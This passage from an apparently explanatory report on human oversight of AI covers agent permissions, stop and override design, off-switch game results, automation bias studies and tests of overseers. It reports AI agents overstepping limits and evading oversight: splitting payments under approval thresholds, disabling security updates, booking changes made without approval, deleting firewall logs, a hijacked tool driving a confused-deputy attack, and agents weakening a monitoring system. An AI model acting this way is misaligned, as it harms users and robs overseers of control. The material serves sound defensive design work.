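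Madras and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for differences in error rates between groups, which makes the model defer less often where the person is biased. Their method requires data on each applicant's group, which a lender may not have. The 2020 study found that abstaining can still work well if the model is equally accurate for every group before it starts abstaining. For the lender, that means first making the score more accurate for people with short credit histories, for example by collecting data on their rent payments, and then adding deferral.

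## Building in stop, override and limited authority

Deferral only helps with cases that a system flags as doubtful. When a system is confident but wrong, or when someone has manipulated it, people need controls that work regardless of its output. Agents need more of these controls than scoring systems do, because an agent can send messages, move money and change records in one task.

### Limits on data, tools and spending

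The earliest control is a limit on what an agent can access. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, meaning the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it can choose its own steps. A designer can narrow the action-space without reducing autonomy. For example, an agent with read-only access to a customer database can choose its own searches, and the worst it can do there is read something it shouldn't. At the other extreme, an agent that operates a whole computer through the screen and keyboard can do nearly anything a person at that desk could.

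The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in four other countries, describes an imaginary company whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, because someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them.

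The designer chooses how finely to divide the permissions. A purchasing agent might read every contract, change none, and pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to 2,000 euros an order and 10,000 euros a week. The payment software should check these limits at the time of each payment, because a permission that was right when granted may be wrong months later. Narrow permissions make the agent stop and ask more often, which the imaginary company wanted to avoid. A reasonable compromise is for staff to grant permissions for a single task and have them expire when it ends.

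The Australian guidance goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out the purchasing agent, however limited its authority.

### Confirmation points

After deciding which actions need approval, the designer decides exactly what each approval covers. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a manager to approve a payment of 12,000 euros to a cleaning firm. If the approval covers only a description, such as "pay the cleaning invoice", a forged email could still lead the agent to change the bank account before the payment is made. If it covers the exact payee, account and amount, any change to these details cancels the approval and the manager sees the request again.

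Confirmation points often fail because the agent finds a way around the threshold. If payments above 5,000 euros require approval, an agent can settle a 12,000-euro bill in three payments of 4,000 without any approval. Software that adds up all payments to the same supplier over a month would catch the split bill. An agent can get around a safeguard without anyone intending harm. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they require restarts.

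### Preview and undo

In August 2026, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), it also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal.

Showing the user a preview of the changes might have prevented this, but an agent could truthfully describe the action as "Book Tuesday's class" and leave out the other customer. A preview should therefore list the actual changes to the records. Even then, it protects the other customer only if the user cares about them. The gym's own software should have limited the assistant's authority by refusing to let it alter another customer's place.

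For each kind of action, the designer has to choose between delaying it and making it reversible. An email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes before it is sent, and deleted files can stay in a bin for a month. An undo can come too late, as when a lender withdraws a loan refusal after the applicant has lost the flat, so it helps to tell users how long an undo will still be useful.

Undoing an agent's action is a form of override, but if the agent still has instructions to get a place in the class, it may take the place again. An override should therefore also block the agent from repeating the action until the user lifts the block.

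### Transfer of control

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 10* requires Australian government agencies to define which conditions trigger a transfer of control from an AI system to a person, and what that person needs to see. Agencies must also give the person a way to take over in time and design the system to regain a supervisor's attention when it lapses.

A hypothetical example shows how a handover can fail to be timely. An agent is negotiating a repayment plan with a borrower, and the lender's offer expires at 5 p.m. An officer would need three minutes to notice the alert, ten to read the conversation and five to reply, so the agent must hand over by 4.42 p.m. If it hands over only after three failed attempts to reach agreement, it may do so at 4.55. The lender's records would show a successful transfer, even though the officer had too little time to reply. A second trigger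 based on the time left would fix this, but it would also pass on some negotiations that the agent would have finished by itself.

The designer must also decide who is in control during the transfer. If the agent keeps talking until the officer has caught up, the officer may offer six months while the agent offers twelve. It is safer to transfer control in a single step when the officer accepts it, and to have the software block the agent's messages until the officer hands the case back. If no officer accepts, the lender needs a fallback, such as extending the offer overnight. A moving vehicle can't pause the way a conversation can, so its fallback must stop it somewhere safe.

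### A stop that leads to a safe state

The "safe state" that Article 14 requires after a stop can change during a task, so the designer has to define it for each stage. The table defines it for a hypothetical care-home robot that lifts a resident from bed to chair.

| Stage when someone presses stop | A stop that does harm | A safe state |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is rolling towards the bed | It finishes the approach first | It stands still with its brakes on |
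| The resident is just above the mattress | It cuts power to the arms and drops her | It lowers her back onto the bed |
| The resident is halfway to the chair | It freezes and leaves her hanging | It sets her down on the nearer of the two |

For this robot, the immediate deactivation that AESIA asks for has to mean abandoning the task at once and ending the movement a few seconds later. But a stop that relies on the robot to finish a movement safely is no use when the robot's software has gone wrong. The designer therefore has to choose how much of the stop to leave to the software. A machine that carries people probably needs a second stop that bypasses the software, with brakes that hold the arms without power and a hand crank for the nurse.

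Stopping a software agent can also leave a task half done. If someone stops it during a transfer, the money may have left one account without reaching the other. Designers can avoid this by grouping such steps so that they either all take effect or are all reversed. Designers also need to identify everything the stop must reach. The Australian guidance notes that some agents can create sub-agents to do part of a task, and a stop that ends only the main agent leaves the sub-agents running. Revoking the credentials they all use is more reliable than closing each program in turn.

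### Logs that let a reviewer reconstruct events

In another of the Australian scenarios, a company gives a software-patching agent broad power to write and delete files. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, destroying part of the record an investigator would need.

Even an intact log can also mislead. In the purchasing scenario, the attacker's payments look legitimate because they went through under the agent's identity. To tell them apart from genuine ones, a reviewer would need to know who or what prompted each payment, what the agent had read beforehand, which permission check allowed it, and what the approver saw on screen.

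Keeping all of this for every action is expensive and builds up a large store of private customer information, so the designer has to choose what to leave out. The Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to record the inputs and outputs that may lead to harm, which suggests keeping full records for payments and deletions and less detailed ones for searches. The agent should not be able to edit any of these records. Its own explanation of a payment can help a reviewer, but it is weak evidence of what happened.

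### Can a system be designed to accept being stopped?

An agent rewarded for finishing a task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even without an instinct for survival, because it cannot finish once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically under what conditions this reason disappears.

The game has one person and one robot, and the robot moves first. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is whatever is good for the person, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth:

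- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for the person's decision is best because the person allows the action only when it is good. The robot gains from leaving its off switch working, since a press is evidence that the action would have been harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad.

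People do err. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

The value of waiting falls below 0 when *e* exceeds 6/14, or about 0.43. Above that, the robot does better to switch itself off. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Their own model of error is more favorable to the person than a constant *e*, because it assumes that people err less often when more is at stake.

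The result changes a lot when the robot is more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's estimated probability that the action is good varies.

| Estimated chance that the action is good | Acting without asking | Waiting | Waiting stops paying when *e* exceeds | What the robot does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% | Switches itself off |
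| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% | Acts without asking |

A robot that is 99% sure that an action is good would bypass a person who errs 8% of the time, the rate assumed for the lender's officers. If the robot's estimate is right, bypassing the person gives the better result on average. But if the true chance is only 60%, the robot loses an average of 2 per action by going ahead, whereas waiting for the same person would have gained almost 5. Poor calibration can therefore send the wrong cases to people and, in this game, also remove the robot's reason to accept a stop.

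Designers cannot solve this by exaggerating the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that doing so strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the system knows something the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the robot may sometimes do better to act without waiting for the person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational.

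In their example, an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user must answer without knowing whether the code is old or modern. A user with version 1.0 says no, because running the code has an average payoff of −1, while a user with version 2.0 says yes, because the average is +2. The overall average payoff is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about modern code. The best policy therefore lets the assistant take some actions without permission.

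One remedy is full communication. The same paper proves that if either side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make every decision. If the assistant's request included the type of code, the user would refuse both bad combinations and the average would be 2, more than the assistant achieves by sometimes acting alone. Including what the system has found out in a confirmation request therefore improves the decision and removes a reason to skip the request. Partial measures are less dependable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best policy defer less often.

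### Learning to avoid the button

A system that learns from experience raises another problem because it also learns from interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors although its designers consider the outside boxes more important. A robot that could block the shutdown might learn to do that instead.

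Orseau and Armstrong want a robot to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's behaviour, such as stopping all movement or stepping back from a cliff. Whether the replacement distorts learning depends on the algorithm. Two common ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate how much reward each action leads to and keep correcting the estimate towards a target:

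- Q-learning: reward now + γ × (estimated value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × (estimated value of the next action actually taken)

When a person interrupts a robot, the interruption forces its next action. The learning algorithm Sarsa counts this forced action, so the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Q-learning ignores the forced action, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is safely interruptible. Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if its learning target uses the action the robot would have chosen by itself.

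The proof covers only the long run, in a world with finitely many situations that the robot can keep revisiting. The robot must also keep exploring, so an interruption must sometimes fail after someone presses the button, with the chance of failure shrinking over time. A designer could accept that in a simulator but hardly in a robot that lifts patients. A simpler solution, which Orseau and Armstrong also show to be safe, is to finish the learning first and add the interruption afterwards. The difficulty remains for systems that keep learning in use.

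The result may not extend to every method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which tests agents in a small world containing a button that disables interruptions, notes that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. Developers widely use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

### Controls outside the model

Both results assume that the designers have already solved a difficult problem. The off-switch game assumes a robot that aims at the person's good, is uncertain what that is, and makes a single decision with the person as its only source of information. If the robot could learn from other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide. Safe interruptibility assumes a correct reward function. Nobody can yet show that a language model trained on text, human ratings and task rewards satisfies either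 set of assumptions.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened parts of the internal system that monitors agents for misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Designers should put the controls where the model cannot change them. Baum and colleagues distinguish training a model to respect limits, building limits into the agent's decision process, and containing the agent from outside, for instance by restricting its network access. The Australian guidance warns that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal, so a spending cap belongs in the payment system, where the agent has no permission to raise it. People should operate the stop from a console that the agent cannot reach, and the stop should revoke the agent's credentials. Logs should go to storage that accepts new entries but does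 not allow deletions. A coding agent should either be blocked from editing the monitoring code or need a person's approval for each change.

Outside controls have gaps too, as the gym's booking system showed, so it is still worth training a model to accept being stopped. They also act only at the limits someone has set. A weekly cap of 10,000 euros stops the purchasing agent from spending 11,000, but lets it spend 9,000 on the wrong supplies unless a person notices.

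## Helping the overseer notice errors

An overseer can have a working stop button and full authority to press it, and still fail to notice an error. Most of the causes lie in the work itself, and they affect conscientious people as well as careless ones.

### Why people miss a machine's errors

Errors are usually rare, so an officer at the invented lender who had just agreed with thirty decisions in a row would have good reason to expect the next one to be right too. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called problems of this kind the "ironies of automation". *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes the main irony, that better automation leads people to pay less attention and leaves them less able to take over.

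Taking over is difficult partly because people lose skills they stop using. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites evidence from endoscopy that doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI's recommendations became worse at diagnosis without it. A loan officer who spends a year confirming scores may similarly lose the habit of reading a file from the beginning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Requiring officers to file a report only when they override the system adds this kind of work.

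In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results on average, but in about 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's figure when hurried.

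Language models may make errors harder to notice, since their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation makes people put less effort into finding an alternative. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

Finally, an override can feel more blameworthy than an approval. An officer who approves a wrong refusal can partly blame the system, but one who grants a bad loan against the score bears the blame alone. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. In Faas and colleagues' workshops on AI grading, one participant looked for students to whom the AI had given too many points and felt bad about lowering their marks, saying "I screwed them up."

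### What happens when the machine is wrong

*Automation bias* covers two kinds of mistake: missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and acting on a flag that is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested both by having 120 senior medical students prescribe medicines in a simulated system with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. With correct alerts, students missed 38% to 47% fewer prescribing errors than with no alerts, depending on the scenario. With incorrect alerts, they missed 25% to 33% more than with none, and they accepted 52% to 66% of false alerts. The participants were students in a simulation, with no patients at risk, but the experiment shows that relying on alerts can help or harm depending on whether the alerts are right.

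Victor and colleagues, who worked at Volvo Cars, studied whether people who are watching an automated system step in when they need to. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving car. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object, because they did not understand that they had to act. Some may have doubted that Volvo would let them hit anything on a test track, so the rate on a public road could differ. The finding suggests that eye tracking, or a record that an officer opened the file, is not reliable evidence of oversight.

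Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The researchers let 238 of them consult a chatbot, which they had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right, while people with it got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale.

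The 80% figure overstates how much participants deferred to the chatbot, because many people would have given its wrong answers anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. The participants also had no duty to check the chatbot, which was wrong about half the time. A lender's system would be wrong much less often, so the lender's officers would have more reason to trust it.

Trained professionals are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others,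 after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every physician had access to the AI, the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. Newer models make fewer errors, which may make the remaining ones harder to spot.

### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of slowing people down. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison groups got advice and an explanation immediately, and one also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to replace. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

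| | No AI | Immediate advice | Slowed-down advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Slowing people down made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Their accuracy across all questions barely improved. Judging from the figures, they were about five points less accurate than the comparison groups when the AI was correct, though this gap could be due to chance. The experiment found no significant difference between the three methods, so it is not evidence that asking for a person's judgment first works better than simply making them wait.

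People rated the slowed-down versions as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Slowing the advice down also mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, that group found the best complete replacement 2% of the time with immediate advice and 11% with slowed-down advice. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

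A 30-second wait on each of the lender's 2,000 uncertain cases would take officers about 17 hours a week. Asking for a judgment first takes longer if the officer would otherwise have skimmed the file, although a ten-minute review should already include enough time for one. The gain would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because the lender's system is wrong on 15% of those cases rather than 25%. *To Trust or to Think* suggests using the strongest measures only on the small share of cases where they are likely to change the outcome. For example, the lender could hide the score at first for applicants with short credit histories.

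### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence did no better than an explanation alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more elaborate signal with 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the cases had planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

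The researchers produced the signals for each case by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. Using several models may explain why the traffic light was more useful than a model's own confidence rating, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The method also requires three more models to assess every case. If all three make the same mistake, the light will be green when it should be red, and an officer who has learned to rely on it may check less than before.

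Explanations have a weaker record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an aid's wrong advice on manoeuvres 61% of the time when the aid was transparent and 51% when it was not. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that transparency helped.

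A reason can make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check, and people defer more as outputs become harder to verify, according to the same review. An officer who reads "high existing debt" can only accept it, but an officer who reads "3,000 euros owed to a phone company since March", with the entry one click away, can ask the applicant about it. The law requires explanations in any case, because overseers have to interpret the output, so the designer's task is to write ones that a busy person can test.

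The choice of buttons matters too, because an officer who can only approve or override has no way to record doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect in its title even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A third button that sends the file to a colleague would help, as long as nobody holds its use against the officer.

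### Time, company and practice

More time per case improves people's own judgment but may not make them question the machine. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit cut the share of puzzles that people solved unaided from 47% to 33%. But those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). This fits the pathology result, where time pressure affected the size of errors more than their number. Loan officers therefore need fewer cases per hour to check decisions properly, which is expensive for the lender, but even with ten minutes per case they can still accept the system's recommendations without questioning them.

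The argument for rotation is that monotony weakens attention. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that people supervising automation struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods, and that their minds wander when the task is dull. Moving officers between the review queue and ordinary casework would break up the monotony and keep their skills in use, but it would require training more people. The Straits Times reports that pilots learn how each mode of automation can fail and that airlines encourage them to fly by hand now and then. Loan officers could similarly decide a few applications a week without seeing the score.

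*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for checking compliance with the AI Act, includes one on whether more than one person oversees each case. But a second reviewer may not help if the two decide jointly. In a flight-simulator study that *Check the box!* summarises, two-person crews who decided jointly were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Separate verdicts, which the AI Act requires for biometric matches, may work better.

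In the same study, people who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than others. This conflicts with the Volvo experiment, where instructions failed, and with the trial in Pakistan, where 20 hours of training left physicians vulnerable to automation bias. The difference may be that the simulator participants had a specific habit to practise. Training can also help people reject incorrect advice without making them more likely to follow correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but the cadets were no more likely to follow correct advice. They differ from the public in many ways besides training, so training may not explain the gap.

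There is better evidence for practice with known answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% for other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. The experiment did not separate the effect of feedback from that of money, covered only seven puzzles and did not test whether the effect lasts.

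Loan officers rarely get such feedback, because the outcome of a loan decision emerges late or never. Planted errors, like those in AESIA's forced-error mode, can supply it. The lender could take old applications with known outcomes, alter the system's decision on some, and tell the officer the answer right after each one. Twenty such cases a month, at ten minutes each, would take each officer a little over three hours. Experience alone does not replace this feedback. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

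### Oversight as a job

Most of these remedies depend on overseers wanting to look for errors for hours. Faas and colleagues therefore treat oversight as a problem of work design, the field that studies how tasks and responsibilities affect motivation. They draw on a model in which good work is stimulating and tolerable, allows mastery and autonomy, and connects people with others. Their 12 participants had trouble with nearly all of these. Some felt useless, bored or tired, and some were willing to finish checking in their free time because they thought any remaining error would be their fault.

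Much of this happened because people didn't know what their job was. The answers looked like ordinary exams, so people went back to marking them. In their paper prototypes, two groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only one for finishing the task. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them. Removing the accept/reject button works for a person on the loop, but the lender can't do that where a refusal needs a signature before it takes effect. It could instead have some officers sign refusals and others look for patterns, and swap their roles regularly.

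Variety in the work helps if it directs overseers to the riskiest cases. Participants found it satisfying to look for students whom the AI was about to fail unfairly, and one wanted to start with the grades the AI was least sure of, "where they need me most". But some chose the tests that were easiest or most fun to check. An officer should be free to choose the order of cases, and perhaps how to investigate them, but not which ones to leave out.

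The groups also asked for feedback, and Faas and colleagues suggest showing overseers how many errors they have caught and how their interventions changed the results. An officer could see how many wrong refusals they reversed last month and how the loans they granted against the score are performing. The lender should count correct approvals too, or officers will learn to override just to raise their numbers. Participants also wanted contact with colleagues, which is easy to provide, and some wanted the AI to appear as a colleague with a name or a face. Faas and colleagues warn that giving the AI a name or face can increase bias, so it is a poor choice for a system whose errors overseers are supposed to catch.

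Overseers need authority to do their job. Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A loan officer, for example, needs to know which errors the system tends to make, have practised overriding and stopping it, and be able to slow the queue when it is too long to check properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that someone should audit a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping, which makes agreement with the system as visible as disagreement.

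Overseers also need protection, because people tend to judge them by what happened rather than by what they could have done. The study of partly automated cars found that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid. If a lender blames its officers in the same way, they will do whatever is easiest to defend, usually agreeing with the score. But removing responsibility altogether would be a mistake. *Check the box!* reports that, in flight simulations, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. A sensible arrangement would hold officers accountable for how they checked a case and the lender accountable for the workload and tools. The case record should then include how long the officer had and what the screen showed, so that an investigator can tell a careless approval from an error that no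 officer could have caught in those conditions.

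## Testing whether the oversight works

A lender can train its officers well, give them enough time and protect them from unfair blame, and still not know how many errors they catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to find out. An auditor can use a checklist to verify, for example, that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been warned about automation bias. Or a tester can have overseers use the system for a set time and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs. The checklist is cheap, but officers who catch nothing could pass it. Measurement costs more and takes more expertise, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest adding measurement where a checklist gives no clear answer, and a checklist cannot show whether officers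 catch errors.

### A test for providers and deployers

A provider can run the following test before release, with people who resemble its customers' staff. A deployer can then repeat it with its own staff and workload.

1. Collect cases with known right answers, including some that the system got wrong.
2. Mix them unmarked into the overseers' normal work, and leave deadlines and caseloads as they are.
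3. Count how many wrong outputs the overseers correct, and how many right ones they overturn.
4. Trigger a fault, and time how long it takes until the system's last effect on anyone.
5. Follow the overrides until they reach the people concerned.

Airports already plant known cases in security officers' normal work. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer spots them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. At the airport they studied, officers found 88% of the planted items. Officers would probably find a smaller share of real threats, because 51 officers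 who rated a sample of the images judged about a third unrealistic. Some guns seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide a weapon.

A planted file in which the system refuses a surgeon for low income would also give the test away. Errors the system has really made are better test cases. Wrong approvals are easy to find among loans that went bad, but wrong refusals rarely show up there, so for those the lender needs files with a provable mistake, such as a debt that belonged to someone else.

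The planted files must also be harmless. AESIA keeps its forced-error mode out of live use for this reason. A lender that mixes planted files into the real queue needs software that blocks every letter and payment they would trigger. Careful officers will phone some of the applicants in these files, so a colleague has to be ready to answer.

The order of the files matters too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, found that they caught hidden defects more often straight after a visible failure, but that this advantage shrank if a correct result came between the two. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The tester should therefore scatter the errors at random and withhold the results until the end. Trainees need immediate answers, so the lender should keep separate files for training.

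*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only whether people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The lender can add new kinds found through appeals and complaints. This problem is greater for agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, and that thorough testing of its many-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. A provider's test before release is therefore mostly a baseline for later tests.

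### What the lender's result means

Suppose the invented lender tests its officers on 2,000 cases, including 200 that the system got wrong. The officers catch 120 of these errors, or 60%, and overturn 36 of the 1,800 correct decisions, or 2%. With only 200 errors in the test, the 60% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07). The 2% is uncertain by less than one point.

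In the test, 10% of the system's decisions were wrong, but among the hard cases that officers review in real work the figure is 15%. Applying the officers' two rates to that figure gives the share of decisions that stay wrong after review:

15% × 40% + 85% × 2% = 6% + 1.7% = 7.7%

This is close to the 8% that the lender assumed when it planned its reviews. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be between 6.7% and 8.7%.

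The 60% catch rate covers only the errors that reach an officer. Of the 500 errors the system makes each week, 300 reach an officer and the officers catch 180, which is 36% of the total. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report a similar end-to-end figure for their own agents, counting the issues that automated monitors never pass on. Less than 0.01% of agent activity at these companies reaches dedicated human safety review, and no company has published a comparable test of its reviewers.

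Real experts can do much worse than the lender's officers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, review would leave 16.9% of the lender's hard cases wrong, up from 15% before review. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a tester can raise the score by planting blatant mistakes. They also often recognised a bad rating without changing their own, so a test should count the decisions reviewers correct rather than the errors they notice.

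Reviewers' speed and confidence are easier to measure than their catch rate, but neither is a substitute for it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Why the override rate says little

The lender's officers overrode the system in 156 of the 2,000 cases, or 7.8%. Officers of very different quality could produce the same number.

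| Errors caught (of 200) | Right decisions overturned (of 1,800) | Override rate | Hard cases still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0 | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| 120 | 36 | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| 48 | 108 | 7.8% | 16.5% |
| 16 | 140 | 7.8% | 20.4% |

The overrides by officers in the last row are no better than random, and their review makes the hard cases worse than no review would.

The override rate can also change when the officers' behavior doesn't. In real work, where the system gets 15% of the hard cases wrong, the officers from the second row would override 10.7% of all hard cases. If a better model cut the errors to 5%, they would override 4.9%. A manager who saw only this drop could not tell whether the system had improved or the officers had stopped reading the cases.

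### Why too many planted errors flatter the result

Planting 1,000 errors instead of 200 shrinks the margin on the catch rate from 7 points to 3, but people search differently when errors are common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss four times as many. These experiments used images, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for loan files, but officers who find an error in every second file will surely read the next one more closely.

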